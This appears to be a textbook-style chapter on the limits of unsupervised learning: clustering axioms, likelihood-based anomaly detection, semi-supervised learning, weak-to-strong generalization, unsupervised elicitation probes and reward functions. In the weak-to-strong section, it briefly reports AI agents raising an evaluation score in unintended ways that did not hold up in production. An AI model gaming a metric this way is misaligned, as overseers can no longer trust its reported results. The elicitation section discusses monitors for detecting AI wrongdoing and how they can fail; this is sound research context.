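Kleinberg also proves that k-means violates Consistency, in a version where each group's centre must be a data point. In one example of his construction, a hundred points are all 1 apart, and ten more are 0.1 apart from each other and 1.5 from the hundred. With two centres, the total squared distance is smallest, at about 99, when there is one in each set. The hundred are then divided into halves, and the distances within each half shrink to 0.1. A centre in each original set would now give a total of about 51, while a centre in each half gives about 23, so k-means splits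 the hundred.

Many people would agree with k-means here, since the hundred points now form two tight clumps. This makes Consistency the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. Kleinberg tried a weaker version, which allows f to subdivide its old groups after such a change. Even with this version, no function satisfies all three conditions, but some fail only because they never put every point in its own group.

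### Scoring a grouping instead of choosing one

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result comes largely from his formalism and is not inherent in clustering. When distances within groups shrink and distances between them grow, confidence in the grouping should not fall. Kleinberg's condition is stricter because it also requires that no other grouping end up fitting the data better. In their example, the data initially fit a grouping into six clusters well, but after such a change they fit a grouping into three better. This can happen if three pairs of clusters move far from one another while the two clusters in each pair stay the same distance apart.

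They therefore apply the conditions to a quality measure, which takes a grouping and the distances and returns a score. Scale-Invariance requires the score to stay the same when all distances change by the same factor. Richness requires every non-trivial grouping to score best for some set of distances. Consistency now requires only that the original grouping's score not get worse. They add a fourth condition, that the score not depend on which points are involved, to exclude measures that favour a specific pair of points.

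Several measures satisfy all four. One, Weakest Link, divides the longest jump needed to get between two points within a group by the shortest distance between groups, and smaller values are better. For the machines, {0 to 4} and {5, 6, 10} scores 4/1 = 4, because getting from 6 to 10 takes a jump of 4 and the groups are only 1 apart. Putting 10 in its own group scores 1/4.

However, the four conditions do not determine which criterion to use. One measure that meets all four divides the average distance between points in different groups by the average distance between points in the same group, with larger values better and trivial groupings scored as 0. It meets Richness because the distances can be chosen so that every distance within the desired groups is 1 and every other distance is 10. The desired grouping then scores 10, and any other grouping scores less, since it must either separate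 two points that are 1 apart or join two that are 10 apart.

The two measures disagree on how to split the numbers 0 to 9 and 11. Weakest Link, where lower is better, gives 1/2 for isolating 11 and 2 for cutting between 4 and 5, so it favours isolating 11. The ratio of averages, where higher is better, is about 1.77 for isolating 11 and 2.36 for cutting between 4 and 5, so it favours the cut. Ackerman and Ben-David's reply refutes the claim that nobody can write consistent requirements for clustering, but it does not identify which requirement fits a user's purpose.

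Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoid the conflict in another way, by letting a method return a tree of groups within groups. When a cluster develops two tight clumps, the tree can keep the cluster and show the clumps inside it, so Consistency no longer forces the method to omit them. Their versions of Kleinberg's conditions can all be met together, even with the added requirement that renaming the points doesn't change the result.

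That last requirement excludes any method that always joins exactly two groups at a time, as standard linkage methods do. If three points are equally far apart, such a method has to join one pair first, though the distances give no reason to choose that pair. A version of single linkage that joins all tied groups at once satisfies every condition, while similar versions of several other popular methods fail. Infinitely many methods still satisfy the conditions, and some produce trees that contradict each other. Any finite collection of these methods agrees on clusters that are far enough apart, but they can disagree on clusters that are closer together.

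### Judging a grouping by its use

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, locate the difficulty outside the mathematics. They argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering method without asking why the user wants groups and what she will do with them. Instead of looking for the best method in general, they propose a taxonomy of clustering problems, so that researchers can develop a suitable evaluation for each kind of use. Specialists at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, reached a similar consensus that universal criteria for evaluating unsupervised learning cannot exist.

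In the factory example, a purpose gives a reason to prefer one grouping over another. An engineer looking for a machine that needs repair has reason to isolate the one with 10 faults. A manager who wants two maintenance plans, each designed for the average machine in its group, has reason to prefer {0 to 4} and {5, 6, 10} if the cost of a poor fit rises with the square of a machine's difference from that average.

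A stated purpose also lets people test the result against something other than the criterion. The engineer can open the isolated machine to see whether it is broken, and the manager can compare costs under the two plans. Both then collect the kind of answers that supervised learning starts from. Developers can also add a few labels before grouping the data, though this requires its own assumptions.

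### High likelihood and unusual inputs

A density model estimates how crowded the data are around each input x. It assigns x a number p(x), called its density or, more loosely, its likelihood. The probability of a region is the integral of p(x) over that region. Training usually maximizes the average of log p(x) over the training examples. Developers can compare models by calculating the same average on examples held back from training.

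Many people have wanted to use these models for anomaly detection, which means flagging abnormal inputs. A car might use one to flag photographs unlike any its pedestrian detector was trained on. The obvious rule is to flag x if p(x) falls below a threshold. Nobody has to define "normal" or collect examples of anomalies, so the specification appears to come from the data alone.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the rule can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for held-back CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so on average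 the model gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a held-back CIFAR-10 photograph.

They found the same reversal with two other kinds of model, and when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The reversal did not occur when they trained a model on house numbers, which then received the higher density. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a later test of Glow on the same pair of collections, in which a random CIFAR-10 photograph received a higher density than a random house number only 6.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

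Researchers have proposed several explanations. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that some blame low-level features, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which dominate the likelihood but have little to do with what a picture shows. Simple pictures score well on these features, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that pictures that compress easily tend to get higher likelihoods. Other researchers think the models have learned the wrong densities.

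An input can have high density and still be unlike the data, even when the density is exactly right. Suppose 3,072 numbers each follow an independent standard Gaussian. The density is highest where all of them are 0, but nearly every sample lies at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55 from that point. A detector that treats high density as normal would rate an input of all zeros as more normal than practically any real sample. One remedy is a typicality test, which accepts an input only if its log density is close to the average for the data.

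### Why the density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which applies to typicality tests too. The same object can be recorded in many equivalent ways, and its density depends on which one the developers choose. If f is a reversible change of description, then for a single number the density changes by the rule

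p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f spreads values apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

Suppose square metal rods have sides of up to 1 centimetre, and the probability density of side length x is 2x, so thicker rods are more common. Somebody might record the area of the rod's end, x², or a stiffness proportional to x⁴, instead of the side length. Any one of these measurements determines the others, so no information is lost. The table gives the probability densities for a thin rod and a thick one.

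| What people record | Density at side 0.2 | Density at side 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Stiffness, x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 |

A detector that uses side length rates the thin rod as more unusual, one that uses stiffness rates the thick rod as more unusual, and one that uses area rates them as equally unusual. All three use the true density of the same rods. A typicality test on area would also accept every rod, because every rod's log density equals the average.

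Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. The score s(x) can be any continuous function that never falls below some positive number. In one dimension, the new description z is the integral of p/s up to x. Its slope is p(x)/s(x), so dividing p(x) by that slope gives z a density of s(x). A suitable description can therefore give the points any ranking. In higher dimensions, it is enough to change a single coordinate in the same way.

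Le Lan and Dinh argue that people rarely choose a description to suit the detector, even if nobody designs one to fool it. An ordinary image file, for example, reflects decisions about lenses, sensors and image processing that engineers made for other reasons. Le Lan and Dinh also construct a picture in which a detector fails on the standard pixel values, without any change of description. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People notice the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of shades with a thousand times the volume of the white range, so black and white have the same density, and a detector flags only the dark grey. Flagging the grey pixels is not absurd, since they are the rarest, but it isn't what people had in mind.

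### What a detector has to assume

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking inputs by density is optimal for detecting anomalies if the anomalies are spread evenly over the space of inputs. Anomalous rods that are spread evenly over side length are not spread evenly over stiffness, so choosing which of the two to measure also means choosing an assumption about the anomalies.

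Developers can state the assumption by writing down a second density q for anomalies and scoring each input by p(x)/q(x). Describing the inputs differently, such as in other units, divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ranking stays the same. But to choose q, developers have to specify what kind of anomaly the detector is for. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related proof that no test can separate a given source from outliers better than chance if nothing is specified about the outliers.

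If q is wrong, a better density model can make a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which normal values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of normal data is the same at −2 and 2, although anomalies are much more likely to be near 2. A detector that uses this density rates a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal value about 85.5% of the time. A detector that treats larger values as more suspicious does so about 92.1% of the time. A Gaussian density model with a mean far below 0 would rank values the same way as this second detector, but it would fit the normal data terribly.

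Simple likelihood detectors can still work well. Kim and colleagues tested one against 13 other methods on 47 tabular datasets. On average, it ranked a normal case above an anomaly 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the next best method, and the reversal that affects photographs was rare. They attribute its rarity to the tables having fewer columns, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them.

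"Rare" has a special meaning here, because Kim and colleagues count a reversal only if most of the other methods do better by a clear margin. On a collection called yeast, the likelihood detector did worse than chance, but this did not count as a reversal because most of the other methods did too. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a user looking for anomalies in the yeast data would still have a detector that tends to score normal examples as more anomalous than the real anomalies. Kim and colleagues could discover this only because somebody had labelled the anomalies in all 47 collections. A user without labels can check only the average likelihood, and a model can get that exactly right even when the detector fails.

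### Learned features

Unsupervised learning can also describe the data with a new set of numbers, called features, each meant to correspond to something a person would recognise. Researchers call the description disentangled if each feature tracks one underlying factor. For pictures of a ball, one feature might give the ball's position and another its brightness.

The data cannot always show whether a model has achieved this. Suppose the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and a program turns them into pictures. Define

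u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A program that recovers z₁ and z₂ from u and v and then draws the picture produces the same distribution of pictures. But changing u alone changes both position and brightness. Both descriptions give every picture the same likelihood, so no number of unlabelled pictures can distinguish between them.

The argument also holds for any other independent continuous factors, because we can stretch each one separately until it is Gaussian, mix them as above, and stretch them back. Le Lan and Dinh prove a related result for anomaly detection. In two or more dimensions, a change of description can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Knowing that the features follow a Gaussian is therefore not enough to tell which inputs are unusual. To prefer one set of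 features over another, developers need labels or a further assumption about how the factors produce the data.

A sparse autoencoder adds such an assumption. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a larger model's internal numbers as a weighted sum of features, using only a few features for each input. Training typically minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features' weights. Researchers hope the features will be easier to interpret than the original numbers.

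Features that nobody wanted can meet this objective. Suppose a model represents each document as the sum of two arrows of length 1 at right angles, one for its language (French or English) and one for its subject (law or medicine). An autoencoder with the four features "French", "English", "law" and "medicine" reconstructs every document perfectly, using two weights of 1, which total 2. An autoencoder with the four features "French law", "French medicine", "English law" and "English medicine", each also of length 1, is just as accurate but uses a single weight of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined features, although a researcher looking for a French detector would want the separate ones.

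Researchers can measure the reconstruction error on held-back inputs and count how many features each input uses. They can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether it learns the same features. Different features would suggest that the objective does not determine a single set, as with the underspecified image models. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since every run might learn "French law" rather than French. Researchers can find out whether a feature detects French only by comparing it with documents whose language is known.

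### Predicting the next word

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. (The units are really tokens, which may be parts of words.) Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for a whole text:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Next-word prediction is the counterpart of density estimation for text, because its objective is to make the average log probability of the training text as high as possible. The text itself supplies the next words, so nobody has to label it.

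Text is made of separate symbols, so stretching the space cannot change its probabilities the way it changed the densities of the rods. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar problem remains, because people decide which texts count as different. Suppose 60% of writers answer A to a question, split equally among ten wordings, and 40% answer B, all in the same wording. Each wording of A has a probability of 6%, so the most probable text is the wording of B, although most writers answered A.

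A model can also meet this objective perfectly and still produce false statements. For example, each entry in a gazetteer might give the year a village was founded, with 100 equally likely years and nothing else in the entry to hint at the right one. For a village that the training text does not mention, the best possible prediction gives each year a probability of 1%. When someone asks the model to complete that village's entry, it writes a fluent sentence with a definite year, which is wrong 99% of the time.

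If the model indicated uncertainty by writing "founding year unknown" half the time, it would do worse on the objective. It would have only 0.5% probability left for each year. Its average penalty on real entries would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the people who wrote the gazetteer knew the dates and always stated a year. The objective rewards the model for resembling those entries.

This result depends on the fact being absent from the training text, nothing predicting it, the source never stating that a fact is unknown, and the model's answers following its predicted probabilities. It does not apply to a village whose date the model has memorised, and a model with access to the gazetteer could look the date up. Developers can also change how the model answers through later training with rewards. But more text from the same source would help only with the villages it mentions, and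 the guessing model would get the best possible score on a test of next-word prediction on new entries.

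## What must be assumed when only some of the data are labelled?

Suppose a factory has vibration readings from 1,000 machines, but engineers have opened only two of them to check for wear. Semi-supervised learning tries to use the other 998 readings as well as the two labelled ones. Those readings show how common each level of vibration is, but not which levels indicate wear. In symbols,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

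where x is a reading and y is its label. Unlabelled data help developers estimate p(x), but the developers want p(y | x), and any p(x) can go with any p(y | x). Balcan and Blum (2005) note that in the standard theory of learning, every function in the chosen class remains possible even if the distribution of inputs is fully known.

Developers therefore need an assumption that connects the inputs to the labels. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes two common ones:

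- **Smoothness:** if two points in a dense region are close together, their labels should be close too.
- **Low-density separation:** the boundary between labels, where p(y | x) = 0.5, should run through a region with few points.

A clustering criterion only divides the data into groups, whereas these assumptions also say what the groups mean.

### Two factories with the same data

Suppose 500 of the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other 500 between 6 and 10. The engineers opened the machine reading 4, which was sound, and the machine reading 10, which was worn. A developer who ignores the unlabelled readings might put the cutoff at 7, halfway between these two readings, while one who assumes low-density separation would put it at 5, in the gap between the two groups.

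In one factory, wear makes a machine vibrate much more, so every machine in the lower group is sound and every machine in the upper group is worn. The cutoff at 5 classifies every machine correctly, while the cutoff at 7 classifies the 125 worn machines between 6 and 7 as sound.

In another factory, the upper group consists of larger machines that vibrate more even when new, and only readings above 8 indicate wear. The cutoff at 5 rejects 250 sound machines there, while the cutoff at 7 rejects 125, so using the unlabelled data doubles the mistakes. The readings and the two labels are the same in both factories, so no algorithm could determine from the data which factory they came from.

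Low-density separation can also mislead when each group has a single label. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives an example with two equally common Gaussian groups, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best cutoff is about 1.66, which misclassifies 8.5% of cases. The sparsest point between the groups is about 2.36, because the wider group spreads towards the narrower one, and a cutoff there misclassifies 10.7%. (The paper's figures of 0.17 and 0.21 match the sums of the two groups' error rates, rather than their averages.) If the means are 0 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the best cutoff is 1, which is the densest point in the data.

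### How many labels can unlabelled data save?

The most favourable theory comes from Castelli and Cover, who in the mid-1990s studied a learner that already knows the exact shape and size of each group but not which label belongs to which. The risk of a wrong match falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples, but only because the learner starts with so much knowledge. If each labelled example points to the right match with probability 90%, one label gives the wrong match 10% of the time, a majority of five labels 0.9% of the time, and a majority of eleven 0.03% of the time.

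Ben-David and colleagues asked what happens without any assumption about the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of p(x), which is more than any number of unlabelled examples could provide, and considered rules with a single cutoff on a line. In the simplest case, some cutoff makes no mistakes. A supervised learner can put its cutoff at the last labelled example on one side. To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most

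ln(1/δ) / ε

labels. A learner that knows p(x) can instead put the cutoff where half the probability between the nearest labelled examples on either side lies to its left. It needs at most

(ln(1/δ) + ln 2) / 2ε.

For an error of 1% at 95% confidence, these formulas give about 300 and 185 labels. The ratio between the two numbers approaches two as the required confidence rises, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of labels by much more than that factor in the worst case.

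The proof stretches the line, just as recording a rod's stiffness instead of its side length stretched the scale. Any smooth distribution can be stretched until it is uniform, and a cutoff on the original line is still a cutoff on the stretched one. Dense groups and gaps therefore give no advantage over evenly spread data unless the learner has some information about where the labels change.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for any class of rules, knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. Golovnev, Pal and Szorenyi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, later found that the factor can grow with the size of the problem. For rules that copy one of n yes-or-no inputs, it is proportional to log n. For the class of all possible functions, knowing p(x) gives no such reduction.

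Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, studied an intermediate case, in which the data form groups and the right answer varies smoothly within each group. They found that, when a gap separates the groups, unlabelled data become superfluous once there are enough labelled data to reveal the gap. Unlabelled data help when there are enough of them to reveal the groups but too few labelled data to do so. The factory with two labels is in this position, provided that its groups correspond to wear.

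### Cause and effect

Developers who know how the data arose may have reason to expect such a connection. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished between predicting an effect from its causes and predicting a cause from its effects. They assumed that the process that produces a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns that cause into an effect.

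Suppose developers want to predict wear from the hours a machine has run. The distribution of hours depends on the factory's orders, which are unrelated to how running wears out a bearing, so more unlabelled records of hours cannot help. Wear causes vibration, so predicting wear from vibration means reasoning from effect to cause. Worn and unworn machines may vibrate in different patterns, so p(x) can contain information about p(y | x). *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes that semi-supervised learning should be impossible from cause to effect and possible in principle from effect to cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks agreed with this prediction.

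Unlabelled data may not help even when it could in principle. Vibration was an effect of wear in both factories, but in one of them the groups came from the size of the machines. Developers can use the direction of cause and effect to rule out some uses of unlabelled data, but they still have to find out what produced the groups.

### Checking the assumption takes labels

Low-density separation is a claim about labels, so testing it requires labels, which are scarce. A gross failure takes few labels to find. In the factory with larger machines, engineers who open five machines at random from the upper group have a 31 in 32 chance of finding at least one sound one. But to show that the cutoff at 5 is wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need to open about 300 machines and find no mistakes, by the rule of three. A supervised learner needs as many labels to find an equally accurate cutoff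 without assuming anything about gaps.

The comparison is more favourable for complicated models. Learning a complicated rule can take far more labels than learning a single cutoff, while the number needed to test a finished model does not depend on its size. Developers can therefore save labels in training and keep some for a test. They don't have to prove the assumption, because a test on representative labelled cases would show the mistakes it causes if it is false.

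Developers can also use labels that they don't count as training data. For instance, they often choose how much weight to give the unlabelled examples by comparing scores on a labelled validation set. Using Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee that one measured error rate is within a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 labels. Anyone with that many labels could train on most of them. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) criticised benchmarks for using such unrealistically large validation sets. They reimplemented several widely used methods and found that researchers often underreported how well simple baselines did without unlabelled data. They also found that performance could fall substantially when the unlabelled data included examples from outside the intended distribution.

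### Labels from a weaker model

Newer methods start from language models that have already learned a great deal from text. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is the name for training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for a person supervising a system more capable than herself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that strong students often did better than their weak teachers. Researchers measure this with the performance gap recovered:

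PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's full score − teacher's score).

The full score is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60%, the student 70% and the fully trained strong model 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The method assumes that the strong student model will find the intended task easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. This is plausible if the mistakes are scattered, but the student can learn to copy systematic ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective. It recommends stopping the student's training early enough to avoid overfitting the teacher's weak labels.

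In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* described an attempt to improve these methods. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion. Two people reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reached 0.97 on a chat dataset after five more days. Anthropic also reports that the agents sometimes raised the score in ways the researchers had neither intended nor anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds in its headline that the results "vanished in production". The agents could submit their work to a server for evaluation, but calculating PGR requires correct answers, which would be missing in the situation the experiment imitates.

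### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained model finds coherent as a set. It gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

The algorithm calculates P(D) by hiding each label in turn, using the model to compute that label's log probability given all the others, and adding up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

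Trying every combination of labels would take too long. ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise U(D) and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search move away from a poor set of labels.

One of the paper's examples has four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to mark them true or false, and the rule that a statement and its reverse must have different labels leaves four. In two of these, the statements favouring honesty and correct code have the same label, which makes the labels easier to predict from one another. The model's learned concept of "harmless" then favours marking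 both true. The logical rule alone cannot determine whether both are true or both are false, because reversing every label would also satisfy it.

The table compares models that used labels from ICM with models that used labels from people or the benchmark. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 |
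| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing which blog author is male | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The supplied labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, while the test used a majority vote of four people. On the blog task, people got only 60% right. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers, on ICM labels and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on maths and code.

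ICM also avoids much of the hidden need for labelled validation data. Wen and colleagues adjusted α based on how quickly the search ran on the training data, without using validation labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the whole procedure is still semi-supervised, because pretraining supplies the prior expectations used to measure coherence in ICM. The assumption is that the labels people want are the ones most coherent under the pretrained model's expectations. Wen and colleagues built a task where this is false. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and made that poem the correct choice. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

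### When another pattern is easier to find

A model can also find a coherent pattern that isn't the intended one, and this failure is harder to notice. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this could happen where people consistently hold a false belief, because a model trained on their writing may treat the belief as the obvious pattern.

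In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for such failures. They compared prompting methods with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from labelled examples of an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) in the hope that what they learned would carry over to a harder one.

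In one test, each maths problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except certain combinations of probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

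In another test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. A random ranking would put a safe sequence above a malicious one 50% of the time. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no method that learned from those examples exceeded 75%. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 87% with a language model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67% with one of 8 billion.

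A third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct label. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but all of them were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic.

They used a prompting method that needs less compute in place of ICM. It relabels the examples over several rounds and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Like most of the other methods, it followed political leaning, but it was the only one to resist a similar distraction in a test on online comments. The results therefore give reason to doubt that ICM would be reliable on such data, but they do not directly measure its failures.

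The experiments also used labels that would not be available in practice. A probe trained without labels can separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is true, so Canavan and colleagues used labels to pick the better direction. They warn that if people use these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways humans would not notice, nobody will have labels to check the methods' results, and a failure could go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

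## Is a reward function a specification?

In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens at each step, instead of labelling the right action for each situation. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high total. A reward function is a specification, because people can judge an agent's behaviour against it. It can be perfectly precise, but it specifies only a ranking of possible ways to behave, and that ranking also depends on the agent's surroundings.

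### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a starting state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, and a Markov reward has the same restriction.

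Suppose a robot that delivers parcels in an office building has two states, full battery and low battery. At each step it can deliver a parcel, for a reward of 2, or recharge, for a reward of 0. Delivering with a full battery leaves the battery low, and recharging makes it full. If the robot delivers with a low battery, it finishes the delivery and then stops, and the staff carry it back and charge it.

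A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

and the value J(π) of a policy π is its average return. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest value. With γ = 0.9 and a full battery at the start, a robot that recharges whenever its battery is low earns 2 at every other step, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. A robot that always delivers earns 2 at every step, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and this policy is optimal.

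Developers can check an agent against the property

J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε.

With ε = 1, the robot passes if it always delivers and fails if it is careful. The designers probably wanted the opposite, but they forgot to count the staff's time. If the reward function subtracted 3 points for each rescue, always delivering would be worth only about 5.8, and the careful policy would be optimal.

The ranking can also change while the reward stays the same. At night there are no staff in the building, so a robot that runs out of power earns nothing more. Always delivering is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 under the original reward, while the careful policy is still worth 10.5. So a proof that a policy is optimal by day doesn't apply at night.

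A computer can find π* exactly in a problem this small. For a car journey or a conversation, nobody knows J(π*), so developers usually estimate J(π) from sample runs and compare it with the results of other agents or people. This estimate has the same limits as any other test score.

### What a reward can express

The parcel robot's designers could fix their mistake by subtracting the cost of a rescue from its reward. A harder question is whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time.

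Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover lotteries, which produce one history or another with given probabilities. They must satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
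- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

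The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth and proved that preferences satisfy all five exactly when there is a Markov reward r for which the utility u of a history obeys

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. Suppose the office wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the robot uses at most 8 units of electricity a day on average. Under plan A, the robot makes 5 deliveries a day and uses 10 units. Under plan B, it makes 3 deliveries and uses 6 units. B is better, because A exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the workshop, where it makes no deliveries and uses 2 units. A now averages 2.5 deliveries and 6 units, and B averages 1.5 deliveries and 4 units. Both are within the limit, so A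 is better. This reversal violates Independence, so no single reward can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained goals in general.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from a fixed environment instead. Under one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if those policies are optimal and no others are. They proved that for some tasks no Markov reward can do this, and a two-state example is enough to show why.

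Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right exit. The manager wants it to use the left exit in one room and the right exit in the other, but doesn't mind which room is which. The policies LR (left in room 1, right in room 2) and RL are therefore acceptable, while LL and RR are not.

Suppose some reward makes both LR and RL optimal from either room, and let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from room s. LR is optimal and goes left in room 1, so

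V*(1) = r(1, left) + γ × (average of V* over the next room).

RL is optimal and goes left in room 2, so

V*(2) = r(2, left) + γ × (average of V* over the next room).

These are the two equations that determine the value of LL. They have only one solution when γ is below 1, because the largest gap between two solutions is at most γ times itself and so must be 0. The value of LL is therefore V* in both rooms, which makes LL optimal too. The same argument with "right" shows that RR is optimal. Any reward that makes LR and RL optimal therefore also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal.

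The manager prefers the right exit in room 2 if the robot went left in room 1, and the left exit if it went right. The axiom of temporal γ-indifference rules this out, because an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can solve the problem. If the state also records which exit the robot used last, the designer can give a reward of 1 each time the robot switches sides. Whether a reward function can express a goal therefore depends on both the goal and what the state records, and designers can often remove the limit once they notice what information is missing. They can also write such tasks in temporal logic, which can state requirements on whole runs.

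Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an algorithm that quickly finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To use it, someone must already know the whole environment and have listed the acceptable policies, so they have a specification before they choose a reward.

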